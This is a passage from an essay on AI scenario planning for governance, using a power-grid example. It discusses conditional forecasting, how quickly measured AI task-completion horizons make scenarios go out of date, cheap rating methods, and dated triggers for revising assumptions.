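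Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show what difference a decision would make. If an expert tells Parliament that there is a 20 per cent chance of a month-long loss of control on the grid, members still don't know whether a minimum crew would reduce that chance to 5 per cent or leave it unchanged. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer such conditional questions and to combine their work with scenario planning.

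Parliament could show whether its exercise influenced the conditions set for the operator with little extra work. The responsible committee would publish its intended conditions before the workshops, then publish the final conditions afterwards and explain the source of each change. If the minimum crew appeared only in the final conditions, and the committee gave the citizens' backcast as the reason, the assessors would have good evidence that their work had affected a decision, though they would have to wait to find out whether it had improved it.

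### How quickly scenarios go out of date

The RAND team worked on its first drafts from October to December 2025, and four leading companies released major new models between 17 November and 11 December. The review, published in 2026, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50 per cent success, tasks that take people nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

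Scenario projects often take months, and AI capabilities can change substantially in that time. The Centre for Future Generations spent about eight months on its set of scenarios. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months on average. At that rate, it would slightly more than double during an eight-month project. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which task length would quadruple. Scenario authors would then have to revise their early chapters before publishing the last one.

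Some faster methods are also cheap. The 234 people who rated GPT-4's stories each received $3.25 for about 14 minutes of work, or roughly $760 in total, not counting fees or the researchers' time. A program such as Polyscene can run again whenever the facts change, although a person still has to notice when its rules need changing too. The danger is that assessors will drop the slow parts, such as finding a patient on a ventilator and listening to her, because a model can produce a hundred fictional ones in a morning.

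Some parts of a scenario go out of date faster than others. A claim about what agents can do may hold for only a few months, while the ages of the grid's engineers, the route of the power line and the rural district's distrust of the operator will change little in a year. To separate the two, an assessor can date each claim about AI and name the event that would require reviewing it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing assumptions about slow progress if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated.

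For the grid, the trigger could be an agent that handles a simulated windless week without help. The assessors would then rewrite the parts about the agents' abilities and check which other parts depended on them. They wouldn't need to ask the steelworkers again how much notice they want before a shift is cancelled.
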